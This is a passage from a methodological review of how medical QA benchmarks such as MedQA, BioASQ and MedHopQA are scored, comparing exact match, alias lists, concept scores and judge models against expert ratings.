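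Some models may also have reasoned far less when the options were hidden, judging by the token totals that Nananukul and Kejriwal publish. Qwen 3.5 9B used its reasoning mode in the multiple-choice condition and averaged about 5,700 tokens per question, including the prompt. Without the options, it averaged about 530. The two MedGemma models averaged about 180 and 210 tokens without the options, including the question, so they can't have written much more than an answer.

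These are the three models whose accuracy fell the most. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models such as MedGemma rely more on the options, but a lack of written reasoning is at least as good an explanation. The multiple-choice prompts may also have been longer, so the totals don't show exactly how much reasoning was lost. The 31-point fall is best read as the combined effect of hiding the options and any other changes in the models' responses.

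### Two other ways to mark a free answer

Cocchieri and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 rewrite each question so that it made sense without its options. GPT-4.1 left the description of the patient alone and changed only the last sentence, for example from "which of the following is the correct next action" to "what is the correct next action". It was told to discard several kinds of question:

- questions that ask for an exception, such as "all of the following except"
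- questions that require ranking or comparing the options
- questions that depend on subtle differences between the options
- questions that would become vague, or have several right answers, once the options were gone

It kept 1,259 of the 1,273 MedQA questions and about 3,000 of the 4,183 in MedMCQA.

The free answers were then marked in two steps. First, Qwen3-32B received the question, all four options and the free answer, and picked the option closest in meaning. A program counted the answer as correct if that option was the right one. Qwen3-32B was more like an answer extractor than a judge model as defined here, because it wasn't given the correct option. Second, if Qwen3-32B found no clear match, Gemini 2.5 Flash decided whether the answer was a valid alternative to the stored one. GPT-5-mini did this when Gemini was the model under test.

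Human reviewers agreed with 95.5% of 300 mappings from the first step. A medical expert with more than 15 years of experience reviewed 200 decisions from the second step and found about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and 12% wrong. At most 10% of answers reached the second step, so errors at that rate would affect only about 1 answer in 100.

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1,035 cases from five datasets, including 600 from MedQA. Every question asked for a diagnosis. They gave each model the patient's findings over several conversation turns, then asked for the diagnosis. A program looked for a close match between the model's diagnosis and one of the question's original answer options. If it found none, GPT-5-mini picked the option that named the same disease, or none, without being told which option was correct. Average accuracy for seven models fell from 76.9%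 with options to 57.0% without them. On the MedQA cases, it fell from 73.7% to 55.8%.

Restricting the questions to diagnoses is useful because "What is the diagnosis?" usually has few reasonable answers, while "Which of the following findings is most likely?" can have dozens once the options are removed. Accuracy on the MedQA cases still fell by 18 points, so awkwardly converted questions can't be the only reason models do worse without options.

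### Do options flatter small models?

The three studies tested some of the same models on MedQA. Each cell gives accuracy with the options, then without them.

| Model | Cocchieri and colleagues | Nananukul and Kejriwal | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% → 90.1% | – | 94.4% → 75.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% → 89.6% | 90.6% → 68.2% | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% → 83.9% | 85.3% → 62.0% | 85.8% → 58.3% |
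| MedGemma 27B | – | 92.0% → 56.1% | 75.3% → 64.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 65.7% → 73.0% | 85.5% → 43.1% | – |

The multiple-choice scores for the GPT models agree to within about a point across studies, but the scores for GPT-OSS-20B without answer options range from 58.3% to 83.9%. For the MedGemma models, even the multiple-choice scores differ. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran these models through a third-party service and got multiple-choice scores 17 to 20 points higher than the other researchers did, so the large drops they found when the options were removed partly reflect an unusually high starting point.

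The studies also reach opposite conclusions about small models. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that multiple choice understates small models' ability. The six they tested, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, averaged 60.0% on MedQA with the answer options and 72.1% without, while the five larger models fell from 89.3% to 87.0%. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice overstates small models' ability. They paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies, and the larger model's average lead grew from 10.1 points with the options to 13.4 without.

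Cocchieri and colleagues removed questions that don't work without options, but this can explain little of the difference between the studies because they removed only 14 from MedQA. Even if GPT-OSS-20B had missed all 14 in the other study, leaving them out would raise its open score there only from 62.0% to 62.7%.

Another explanation is that they accepted valid answers outside the option list. At most 10% of answers went to the second step, so this could add no more than 10 points. The two open scores for GPT-OSS-20B are 21.9 points apart, so filtering and valid alternatives together leave at least 11 points unexplained. For MedGemma 4B, they leave at least 19 points unexplained.

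The first marking step could account for much of the rest. In one example, the right treatment for a patient's itchy eyes appears to be ketotifen eye drops, and GPT-5-mini suggested antihistamine drops such as olopatadine, a different drug of the same type. Qwen3-32B mapped this answer to ketotifen, since the other three options were an antibiotic, a steroid and warm compresses. That match is medically fair, but a judge that saw only "ketotifen eye drops" might well have rejected the answer. The marker saw the options, which were hidden from the model under test, so a roughly right answer could still earn full credit.

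The instructions may have made this worse. If several options were similar, Qwen3-32B was to choose the one that was "most precise and medically correct", which encourages it to answer the question itself and attribute that answer to the model under test. The 95.5% agreement doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that people given the same options usually made the same choice.

Lenient marking would also explain why the small models gained the most, since false acceptances inflate weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. The range of the small models' scores narrowed from 52.5–65.7% with the options to 67.5–74.4% without them. It is odd for a model to produce an answer that it can't pick from a list of four. The wrong options may mislead small models, as Cocchieri and colleagues suggest, but this would have to happen very often to produce a 12-point rise.

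Showing the options to the marker does not always produce high scores. GPT-5-mini also saw them when it marked answers for Fang and colleagues, but it had stricter instructions. It had to treat two diseases a doctor might consider for the same symptoms as different answers, and to choose none of the options if it couldn't decide. The amount of reasoning probably matters too. Cocchieri and colleagues either asked for step-by-step reasoning or used models that reason by default, while Fang and colleagues set GPT-5-mini to its minimum reasoning effort.

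The claim that multiple choice inflates small models' scores more than large models' is also uncertain. Without the options, the larger models' lead grew in percentage points, but it did not grow when Nananukul and Kejriwal compared odds, which account for strong models scoring close to 100% with the options. Two of their six small models, Qwen 3.5 9B and MedGemma 4B, are also among the models that seem to have reasoned much less without options. In the MedQA results from Fang and colleagues, the three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters lost 15 points on average, while the other four lost 20.

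Hiding the answer options probably lowers the accuracy of both small and large models, by an amount that depends heavily on the marking rules and on how much the models reason. It is unknown whether small models lose more accuracy than large ones.

### Faulty questions

None of the three studies had a physician recheck the MedQA answer key, so none provides an expert estimate of how many MedQA questions are faulty. The veterinarian who reviewed 50 verdicts flagged two answer keys, or 4%. With so few checks, the true share could be from about 1% to 14%. The sample also mixed MedQA with the other two exam collections.

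Claude Opus 5.5's audit, mentioned earlier, flagged 65 of the questions that every model missed. It also covered 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed and flagged 60 of them, but only 4 as plainly wrong. It flagged none of the 60 questions it sampled from those that every model got right. The 125 flagged questions make up 4.1% of the 3,076 in the four benchmarks. If the audit's judgments are right, that is a minimum, because it skipped about a third of the questions and only sampled the ones that every model got right. Removing all 125 raised every model's multiple-choice accuracy by 2 to 3 points and left the ranking unchanged, except that it separated two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

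Hiding the options can also make a question faulty, because the stored answer may no longer be the only good one. Physicians seem to find many more such problems than GPT-4.1 did when it discarded 1.1% of MedQA. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, six medical experts marked free-text answers to exam questions that a program had selected as suitable without options. They rejected the question itself as invalid in 167 of 1,200 cases (14%). That rate may not apply to MedQA, which draws on different exams.

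GPT-4.1's filter missed at least one MedQA question that clearly can't be answered, because it depends on a picture of a young woman's nails that no model received. GPT-5-mini guessed that the nails were spoon-shaped, a sign of iron deficiency, and gave the blood results that would follow. None of the answer options relates to iron deficiency, but Gemini accepted the answer as a valid alternative because the reasoning was sound given the missing picture. Accepting alternatives corrects for incomplete answer keys, but it can reward a sensible guess about the wrong disease.

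### Exact match and judge accuracy on the same answers

None of these studies reports both exact-match and judge-model accuracy for free-text answers to MedQA alone, but two come close enough to allow a rough estimate of the difference between the two scores.

Nananukul and Kejriwal report that 3,892 free answers repeated the right option word for word. About half of their questions come from MedQA. They don't say how many answers they searched, but the twelve models wrote 30,912 in total. If they searched all of them, exact-match accuracy would be about 12.6%, against a judge accuracy of 50.9%, a gap of about 38 points. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted all 3,892 matches, so *c* in the gap formula is 0, and exact match would find only about a quarter of the answers that the judge accepted. The right options average 3.4 words, so exact match can miss most accepted answers even when the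 references are short.

When Fang and colleagues added GPT-5-mini to their scoring program, the average accuracy of the seven models rose from 35.0% to 57.0% on the same answers. The difference would probably have been larger than 22 points if they had started from exact match, because the program already accepts similar strings. For example, its rules would normally accept "pneumonia" for "pneumococcal pneumonia". These figures cover all five datasets, and 58% of the cases came from MedQA.

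Some of the 22 points probably come from wrong answers that GPT-5-mini accepted. Two physicians reviewed a sample of its decisions and confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it accepted. If that rate applied to all the additional answers it accepted, about 15 of the 22 points would remain and average accuracy would be close to 50%.

Both methods ranked the seven models in the same order, unlike in many comparisons in earlier sections. The models had to end every response with a line naming a single disease, which left little room for differences in style. Adding GPT-5-mini therefore raised every model's score by a similar amount, between 19.6 and 25.9 points.

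## BioASQ and other short-answer tasks

BioASQ factoid questions ask for a name, so their answers are less constrained than PubMedQA's three labels but more constrained than answers to MedQA without options, which can be whole phrases. Contestants submit the name on its own, so scorers don't have to extract it from a paragraph. Names have variants, but the reference answer comes with a list of aliases, and BioASQ's experts read the submissions and add correct names they had missed. Exact match should therefore wrongly reject fewer answers here than on most free text.

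### BioASQ's official measures

Under BioASQ's *Evaluation Framework Specifications*, a system answers a factoid question with up to five names, ordered by confidence. A name is correct if it is the reference name or a listed synonym. BioASQ calculates three scores from these lists:

- Strict accuracy is the share of questions for which the top name is correct.
- Lenient accuracy is the share for which any of the names is correct.
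- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the official measure, averages 1/*j* over the questions, where *j* is the position of the highest correct name. A question with no correct name contributes 0.

The table applies them to the mononucleosis question, with "Human herpesvirus 4" on the alias list.

| Names returned, in order | Strict | Lenient | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human herpesvirus 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
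| Cytomegalovirus; Epstein-Barr virus | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cytomegalovirus; adenovirus; Epstein-Barr virus | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Cytomegalovirus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that gave answers like these to four questions would have a strict accuracy of 25%, a lenient accuracy of 75% and an MRR of 0.46. MRR is never below strict accuracy or above lenient accuracy, but it isn't the share of questions answered correctly. Strict accuracy is the best of the three to compare with exact match on other datasets, because it allows only one attempt.

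For list questions, BioASQ calculates F1 over whole names instead of words. Suppose the reference answer to "Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?" is sorafenib, vemurafenib, dabrafenib and encorafenib. A system returns sorafenib, vemurafenib and trametinib, which inhibits a different kinase. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4, so its F1 is 0.57. If the alias list includes Nexavar, a brand name for sorafenib, a system gets credit for either name, but only once if it returns both. The official score is the average F1 over all list questions.

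BioASQ officially scored yes/no questions by accuracy until its sixth edition, which switched to macro-F1, also used for PubMedQA. *Task 13b*, BioASQ's results page for the 2025 contest, lists an entry called bioinfo-0 that scored 70.6% accuracy but only 41.4% macro-F1 on one batch of 17 questions, exactly what a system would score by always answering "yes".

BioASQ automatically scores paragraph-length answers with ROUGE, a family of measures of word overlap with a reference answer. ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and ROUGE-SU4 counts shared single words as well as pairs of words up to four apart. The official ranking uses neither score. It is based on experts' marks from 1 to 5 for readability, including all the necessary information, leaving out irrelevant information and avoiding repetition.

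BioASQ warns on its results page that good ROUGE scores don't always imply good manual scores. In the same batch, experts gave the entry with the highest ROUGE-2 F1 (0.277) an average of 4.13 for including the necessary information. They gave UR-IW-4 an average of 4.48, although it scored 0.182 on ROUGE-2.

### How expert review changes the scores

When the experts review the submissions, they can add new items to a list answer as well as missing synonyms. *Overview of BioASQ Tasks 13b and Synergy13 in CLEF2025* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary results, published before this review was finished. The results page includes the experts' manual marks, so its figures presumably date from after the review.

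The table compares the two versions for five entries in batch 2 of Phase B, in which systems receive relevant articles and excerpts chosen by the experts. The batch had 27 factoid, 19 list and 17 yes/no questions. Each cell gives the preliminary percentage, then the later one.

| Entry | Strict factoid accuracy | List precision | List recall | List F1 | Yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
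| UniTor_2 | 70.4 → 74.1 | 34.6 → 35.3 | 47.2 → 39.8 | 38.1 → 34.5 | 94.1 → 88.2 |
| dmiip2024 | 59.3 → 59.3 | 57.2 → 57.2 | 65.6 → 55.0 | 60.1 → 54.2 | 100 → 94.1 |
| IISR first submit | 51.9 → 51.9 | 49.6 → 51.1 | 52.1 → 43.3 | 49.5 → 45.0 | 94.1 → 88.2 |
| Fleming-1 | 37.0 → 40.7 | 52.6 → 52.6 | 55.2 → 46.4 | 52.1 → 46.4 | 100 → 94.1 |
| BioASQ baseline | 18.5 → 18.5 | 26.9 → 27.2 | 38.3 → 29.0 | 25.3 → 21.8 | 47.1 → 52.9 |

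Factoid scores generally rose, as expected, so the preliminary scores had slightly understated performance. One factoid question is worth 3.7 points in this batch, and most entries gained one question or none on strict accuracy. Lenient accuracy sometimes rose more, because a system that returns five names has more chances to match a new synonym. The largest gain among these entries and their close rivals was UR-IW-3's, from 55.6% to 66.7%, or three questions.

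List scores fell, so the preliminary results overstated performance on lists. The precision of dmiip2024 did not change, which suggests that the experts accepted none of the names previously counted as wrong. But its recall fell by more than 10 points, presumably because the experts had added correct items that other systems had found. Adding an item to the reference, unlike adding a synonym, lowers the score of every system that left it out. In the Raf example, adding regorafenib would cut the system's recall from 2/4 to 2/5 and its F1 from 0.57 to 0.50, with no change in its answer.

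The yes/no scores probably changed because the experts switched one reference answer from "yes" to "no" in their review. All 21 entries with a perfect preliminary score dropped to 16 out of 17, while the baseline got one more question right. Always answering "yes" would have scored 11 out of 17 before the review and 10 afterwards. If the new answer is right, those 21 entries had received credit for the same wrong answer.

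The review also makes it harder to compare contestants with models tested later. The later models are scored against alias lists that include the contestants' wording, but no expert reads the later models' answers. In batch 2, the review raised many contestants' scores by only one factoid question. The disadvantage may therefore be small for a model that writes names in the usual way, but it could be much larger for one that doesn't.

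### A perfect yes/no score and 38.5% on factoids

In batch 1 of Phase B in 2025, the entry called "IISR first submit" answered all 17 yes/no questions correctly but only 10 of the 26 factoid questions, a strict accuracy of 38.5%. Its lenient accuracy and MRR were also 38.5%, so whenever its list included a correct name, that name came first. There was a similar gap in the 2023 contest, where an entry called IISR-1 scored 100% on yes/no questions and 42.1% on factoids in its first batch, according to BioASQ's *Task 11b*.

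Part of the difference comes from guessing. Always answering "yes" would have scored 70.6% in this batch, whereas a random guess at a gene or drug is almost certain to be wrong. The question counts are also small. With 17 out of 17 correct, a system's true accuracy could be as low as about 80%, and with 10 out of 26 it could be anywhere from about 20% to 59%. Those ranges don't overlap, so factoids really were harder for this system under BioASQ's scoring, but the 61.5-point difference is only a rough estimate.

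Most of the 16 missed factoids are probably not due to unlisted synonyms. These scores come from the results page with the experts' marks, and by then the experts should have added any ordinary synonym that a system had submitted. In batch 2, the experts' review did not raise the same entry's strict accuracy. Some of the 16 answers may be plainly wrong, and others may be too broad, too specific or a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question. BioASQ publishes only totals for each entry, so the proportions are unknown.

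The other entries suggest that some questions in batch 1 had reference answers that were unusually hard to match. The best strict accuracy was 14 out of 26. The best lenient accuracy was 16 out of 26, which nine entries reached, compared with 22 out of 27 in batch 2. If those nine entries missed mostly the same ten questions, either the questions were hard or their reference answers were narrower than the questions.

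Formatting can also affect yes/no scores. Five entries in batch 1 scored 5 out of 17 (29%), the same as a system that always answered "no". The same five scored between 82% and 94% in batch 2. Their biomedical knowledge is unlikely to have improved that much in two weeks, so a fault in their output or in answer extraction is a more likely explanation.

### What failed matches contain

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) examined individual failures, which BioASQ's totals don't show. They tested whether a language model could explain why an automatic metric had rejected an answer, and wrote their own explanations for comparison. Their data include 27 BioASQ answers from an open model that received retrieved documents with each question. Every answer had failed substring match, meaning that none contained an accepted reference string.

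The human annotator put 12 of the 27 failures in a group called "no verbatim match". Three more were different formulations of the answer, and another three gave a different list from the reference. The remaining nine included misread documents and searches that found irrelevant ones. Judging by the group names, about 15 failures, or just over half, were mainly problems of wording. The three list answers could be right or wrong.

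These shares are not error rates for BioASQ, because the sample contains only answers that the metric had rejected. To keep the sample varied, Chirkova and colleagues included at most eight cases of the same issue per dataset, so the group of 12 presumably combines several narrower issues. They also left out answers with more than one problem, questions whose reference looked wrong and cases that the annotator lacked the expertise to judge. The cap could make wording problems look rarer than they are, and the last exclusion probably removed some of the harder medical errors.

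A larger alias list can't repair every failure. In one case, the reference was "Leishmania species", a group of parasites, and the model gave a different answer. The annotator judged the question ambiguous and both answers correct, each under a different reading. GPT-4o attributed the failure to a missing reference string, which correctly describes what the metric did but misses the ambiguity in the question.

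GPT-4o's explanations agreed with the annotator's on 66.7% of the BioASQ cases, as judged by another model. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. Even so, its answer in the *Leishmania* case is a reason not to rely on a model's explanation of a mismatch when deciding whether the answer being scored was right.

### Judge accuracy on BioASQ factoids

No published study seems to report both exact-match and judge-model scores for the same BioASQ factoid answers, so the gap between the two is unknown. The data for measuring it exist.

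Some BioASQ papers mention an "LLM-as-judge", but the term can refer to part of the answering system rather than a scoring method. In *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026), the judge chooses among candidate answers before the team submits them, without access to a reference answer. In one batch without expert-selected documents, this step raised list F1 to between 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.18 to 0.25 for a plain vote among several models. BioASQ scores the submissions with its official measures, so the increase reflects better answers rather than more lenient scoring.

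A proper comparison would give the judge model the same alias list that the string metric uses, because the judge may not know an obscure synonym for a gene. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) has a suitable prompt for general-knowledge questions. The judge receives the question, the reference answer, the other acceptable answers and the answer being scored. It counts any listed alternative as a full answer and also accepts equivalent names, spellings and number formats that aren't on the list.

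Under that prompt, the judge must also reject an answer that names several possibilities without choosing one. A BioASQ submission listing five names would fail this rule even if the top name were right, so the judge should see only that name. The resulting accuracy would be comparable with strict accuracy, but not with lenient accuracy or MRR.

With the reviewed alias lists, the gap would mostly come from correct names the experts overlooked and wrong names the judge accepted. It would probably be much smaller than the 41-point gap on clinical notes. A single batch would give only a rough estimate, since each answer in a batch of 26 is worth 3.8 points, but the four 2025 batches together have 95 factoid questions.

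### MedHopQA and concept scoring

The organisers of MedHopQA, the contest dataset behind the earlier "Chr.2" example, built their alias lists differently, taking synonyms from three reference databases: MONDO for diseases, NCBI Gene for genes and NCBI Taxonomy for organisms. *MedHopQA* (2026) describes 1,000 questions, each written to require information from two Wikipedia articles. The organisers hid them among 10,000 public questions and withheld the answers, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

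Databases can supply thousands of synonyms without anyone reading the submissions, but they cover only certain kinds of things. For example, MedHopQA asks about chromosomes and medical specialties, and none of these three databases catalogues either. BioASQ's experts can accept any correct name, whatever it refers to, but only if a contestant submits it.

MedHopQA has two official scores, exact match and a concept-level score. *MedHopper*, a paper about one of the competing systems, describes exact match as a comparison after lowercasing, removing punctuation and mapping synonyms to a common form, so this report counts it as an alias-list match. The concept-level score is the share of answers whose biomedical concept agrees with the reference. It uses MedCPT, a model built for searching the biomedical literature.

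MedCPT is an embedding method, not a judge model, so the concept score minus exact match is not a gap as defined here.

Exact-match scores can be high on this kind of question. Jung, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble multi-retrieval methodologies with reasoning model decision in multi-step biomedical QA*, report 84% for the system they entered in the contest. The system generates three candidate answers with different search methods, and another model picks one or writes its own. With newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, it reached 87%.

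Jung and colleagues calculated the scores in their analyses with plain exact match because the organisers haven't released the list of accepted synonyms. They lowercased the text and removed articles but accepted only the reference name, so they treat these figures as a lower bound on what the official scorer would give. The contest limited short answers to three words. Even without synonyms, answers can match the reference most of the time if they are short names and the system is built to produce them.

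Early tests used the 45 public development questions. GPT-4o scored 60% without documents and 87% in the best version with Wikipedia passages. Much of this 27-point gain probably came from added knowledge, but the reference answers also come from Wikipedia, so the passages may also have helped the model choose the expected form of a name. Exact match can't separate the two effects. A judge model could help, because a change in wording alone should have little effect on its score.

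### Shorter answers and the CaresAI runs

The CaresAI team's results in the same contest show how poorly exact match can work when a model doesn't limit its answers to short names. Abdel-Salam and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 8B on biomedical questions from other sources, using short answers, long answers or both. On their validation questions, all three scored about 50% by exact match and about 80% by concept score.

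The sample behind that 30-point difference may have been tiny, which would make it weaker evidence of correct answers in the wrong form. The paper describes the validation set as 1,000 questions in one place and the development set as 45 in another. *UETQuintet at BioCreative IX* (2026), from another team in the contest, also reports 45. With 45 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

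The scores on the 1,000 test questions were much lower:

| Training answers | Exact match | Concept score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and long | 20% | 31.2% | 11.2 |
| Short only | 0% | 11.4% | 11.4 |
| Long only | 0% | 22.5% | 22.5 |

The model trained only on short answers had the lowest concept score and no reported exact matches, even though its prompt asked for "a concise short answer". A loss of medical knowledge would not easily explain a fall from about 50% to 0%, so the cause is probably a consistent fault in the format.

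Abdel-Salam and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the drop to answers that were too long or in the wrong form. For example, when asked which autoimmune disease is associated with chronic hives and can cause dry eyes and a dry mouth, the model correctly named Sjögren's syndrome but added a sentence about the glands it affects, which is enough to fail exact match. The model also made errors that cleaning up the answer could not fix. When asked which protein aggregates occur in familial British dementia, it ended by calling them "amyloid-related", which is too vague to identify the protein.

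To shorten the answers, the team prompted the model a second time to extract the exact phrase or entity from its own response. If three attempts produced no valid short answer, the program kept the long one. The long answer may be useful to a reader, but it almost always scores zero under exact match.

Exact match rose to 49% in an unofficial test after further changes to the prompt and some light clean-up. Abdel-Salam and colleagues don't say how much each change contributed. A new prompt can change the answers as well as their format, so some of the 29-point rise over the best official run may come from better answers rather than better formatting.

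The best official run had a concept score of only 31.2%, yet the revised system matched the reference string on 49% of the questions. Either the new prompt produced many more correct answers, or the concept score, like exact match, had penalised long and badly formatted ones. The second explanation is plausible because extra sentences change a text's embedding. If it is right, the 11-point difference between the two official scores understates how many correct answers exact match rejected.

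Abdel-Salam and colleagues found that untrained versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 7B scored close to zero by exact match mostly because their answers were wrong or irrelevant, rather than because of formatting. Qwen scored close to zero even though it followed the requested format better than Llama. The two models answered about 80% of the questions about medical specialties correctly, but often invented answers about genes, chromosomes and rare diseases.

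## How often judge models agree with medical experts

No human checked the judge in the clinical-notes study, but other researchers have tested judges on expert-graded samples, which are sets of answers that qualified people have also marked. The best judges come close to physicians on short answers, but agreement on longer ones ranges from good to almost none. Measured agreement also depends heavily on which statistic a paper reports.

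### Four statistics from one table

Suppose an expert and a judge model both mark 100 answers from a strong model:

| | Expert accepts | Expert rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

- Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the two verdicts match: (88 + 3)/100, or 91%.
- Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance. Someone accepting 95% of answers at random would agree with this expert 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86), or 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.
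- Sensitivity is 88/90, or 98%.
- Specificity is 3/10, or 30%.

Agreement is high, at 91%, even though the judge accepted seven of the ten wrong answers. A program that accepted every answer would score 90% on agreement and 0 on kappa. Many papers instead report precision and recall, which is another name for sensitivity. Precision is the share of accepted answers that the expert also accepts. Here it is 88/95, or 93%, which is also high despite the judge's leniency.

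If the same judge scores 100 answers from a weaker model that gets only 50 right, with the same error rates, it accepts 49 of the correct answers and 35 of the wrong ones. Agreement drops to 64% and kappa to 0.28. Checking a lenient judge only on a strong model's answers can therefore make it look reliable.

Percent agreement can also be higher for one model's answers than for another's while kappa is lower. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* introduces MedQADE, a benchmark for which ten physicians marked answers from several models. Pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was slightly lower for the 4B model (0.618 against 0.656). The physicians considered only about 14% of the 4B model's answers correct, so two people rejecting most of them at random would often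 agree.

### Short answers

Byun and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge short answers about medical images. On 500 answers, it agreed with the larger Qwen3-30B 94.8% of the time and with GPT-5 92.2% of the time. But most of this agreement comes from the 410 answers that all three models rejected. The kappa between Qwen3-4B and GPT-5, calculated from the published counts, is only 0.60.

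One expert then marked 125 of the answers: the 35 that every judge accepted, 35 of the 410 that every judge rejected, and all 55 on which the judges disagreed. The last three columns of the table below cover only those 125 answers.

| Judge | Accepted, of 500 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 (12.8%) | 75% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86 (17.2%) | 96% | 75% | 86% |
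| GPT-5 | 45 (9.0%) | 56% | 96% | 96% |

Qwen3-30B scored the same answers almost twice as high as GPT-5 did. The expert accepted 77 answers, so the true score is about 15% if the 375 unmarked answers were all wrong.

The specificities are misleadingly low because the expert saw every disputed answer but few of the answers that all three judges rejected. If the answers the expert did not mark were all wrong, even Qwen3-30B rejected 97% of the wrong answers. The sensitivities may be too high, because all three judges rejected any correct answers among the unmarked ones. The 500 answers may also be unusual, since Qwen3-4B accepted only 13% of them, compared with between 34% and 59% of each model's open-ended answers in the main results.

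GPT-5's main fault was rejecting too many answers. It alone rejected 27 answers, and the expert accepted 23 of them. Many were paraphrases, like the "no disease" for "none" mentioned earlier. Byun and colleagues prefer a strict judge because false acceptances inflate accuracy, while false rejections only make the score conservative. This reasoning is weak for comparing models, because a judge that rejects paraphrases penalises the models that paraphrase most, as exact match does.

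The judge in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave scores that were too high. It marked 743 free-text answers that medical experts had also marked, with a kappa of 0.649. The experts accepted 220 answers and the judge 270. Those figures are enough to reconstruct the whole table:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 187 | 83 | 270 |
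| Judge rejects | 33 | 440 | 473 |
| Total | 220 | 523 | 743 |

The judge accepted 85% of the answers that experts marked correct (sensitivity) and rejected 84% of those they marked wrong (specificity). Because there were more than twice as many wrong answers as correct ones, it made 83 false acceptances but only 33 false rejections. It therefore marked 36.3% of all answers correct, compared with 29.6% for the experts.

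Some of the false acceptances probably come from faults outside the main answer. A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements and found recurring causes, including errors in unnecessary content, invented terms that mixed Polish with English or Latin, and real terms used in the wrong sense. The experts tended to penalise these faults, while the judge relied more on overlap with the reference.

MedQADE provides the best result for judge models on short answers. Its questions are medical flashcards with one blank to fill in. Ten physicians each marked five models' answers to 200 of these questions, and nine judge models marked the same answers by the same criteria. One of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' majority verdict. Each physician's kappa against the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709, which is too close to the judge's result to tell the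 two apart.

The other eight judges ranged from 0.616 (GPT-5.4 Mini) down to 0.327 (Gemma 3 4B), so one judge's good result doesn't show that judge models in general agree with experts. Voting didn't help: the best combination of five judges scored 0.695, even though the researchers picked it using the same answers it was scored on.

Agreement can be even higher on narrower tasks. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 performed tasks such as extracting a final diagnosis or finding a diagnosis's position in a list. As judged by one clinician, its precision was at least 0.95 and its recall at least 0.96 on every task.

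### Longer answers

In *HealMed*, the judge model GPT-5.5 rated long answers to health questions from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including completeness and safety. Medical experts rated 45 of the same answers in each of three languages. The table compares the average ratings. The concordance coefficient is 1 if the two sets of ratings are identical, and it falls if one set is consistently higher.

| Language | Experts' mean | Judge's mean | Within one point | Concordance |
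|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

The judge scored Chinese and Japanese answers lower than the experts did, mostly on how closely an answer followed the reference. On that criterion, the experts gave Japanese answers an average of 4.76, and the judge gave them 3.71.

These results don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse at judging Japanese. Its average score hardly changes between languages, while the experts' average is 0.84 points higher for Japanese than for Thai. The Japanese answers may have been better in ways the judge missed, or the Japanese experts may have been more generous. Scores from a second expert in each language would help distinguish these explanations, but *HealMed* gives no figure for agreement between experts. The Japanese experts' average was also close to the maximum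 of 5, which leaves little variation in their scores and makes low concordance more likely.

Completeness is a good test of whether a judge needs reference material. In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave the judge GPT-OSS-120B a question about UK public health guidance, the relevant passage and a reference answer. Two experts marked the same 100 responses. The judge agreed with the experts most on completeness and adherence to the guidance, and less on clarity and factual consistency.

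In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had judge models look for dangerous omissions without a reference answer. On 540 answers marked by clinicians, the judges had a 49% to 56% chance of rating a complete answer above an incomplete one, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. One version of GPT-5 Mini caught practically every incomplete answer, but it also flagged almost all the complete ones.

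Even when a judge model and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A judge that reaches the right verdict for a different reason may not do so on the next set of answers.

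### Related models, different authors and repeated runs

A judge may favour its own answers or those from related models. MedQADE tested this by comparing each judge's verdicts with the average verdict of judges from other model families on the same answers. Four of the five judges that had also written answers accepted their own more often than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own 4.4 points less often. Judges also favoured answers from another model in their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points.

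This comparison doesn't fully separate favouritism from general leniency, because a judge that accepts too many answers from every model would also accept more of its own than the outside judges do. A cleaner test would measure how much more often the judge accepts unrelated models' answers than the outside judges do, and subtract that difference. Still, a bias of 8 to 16 points would matter a great deal in a study like the one on clinical notes, where Qwen3-8B graded its own output.

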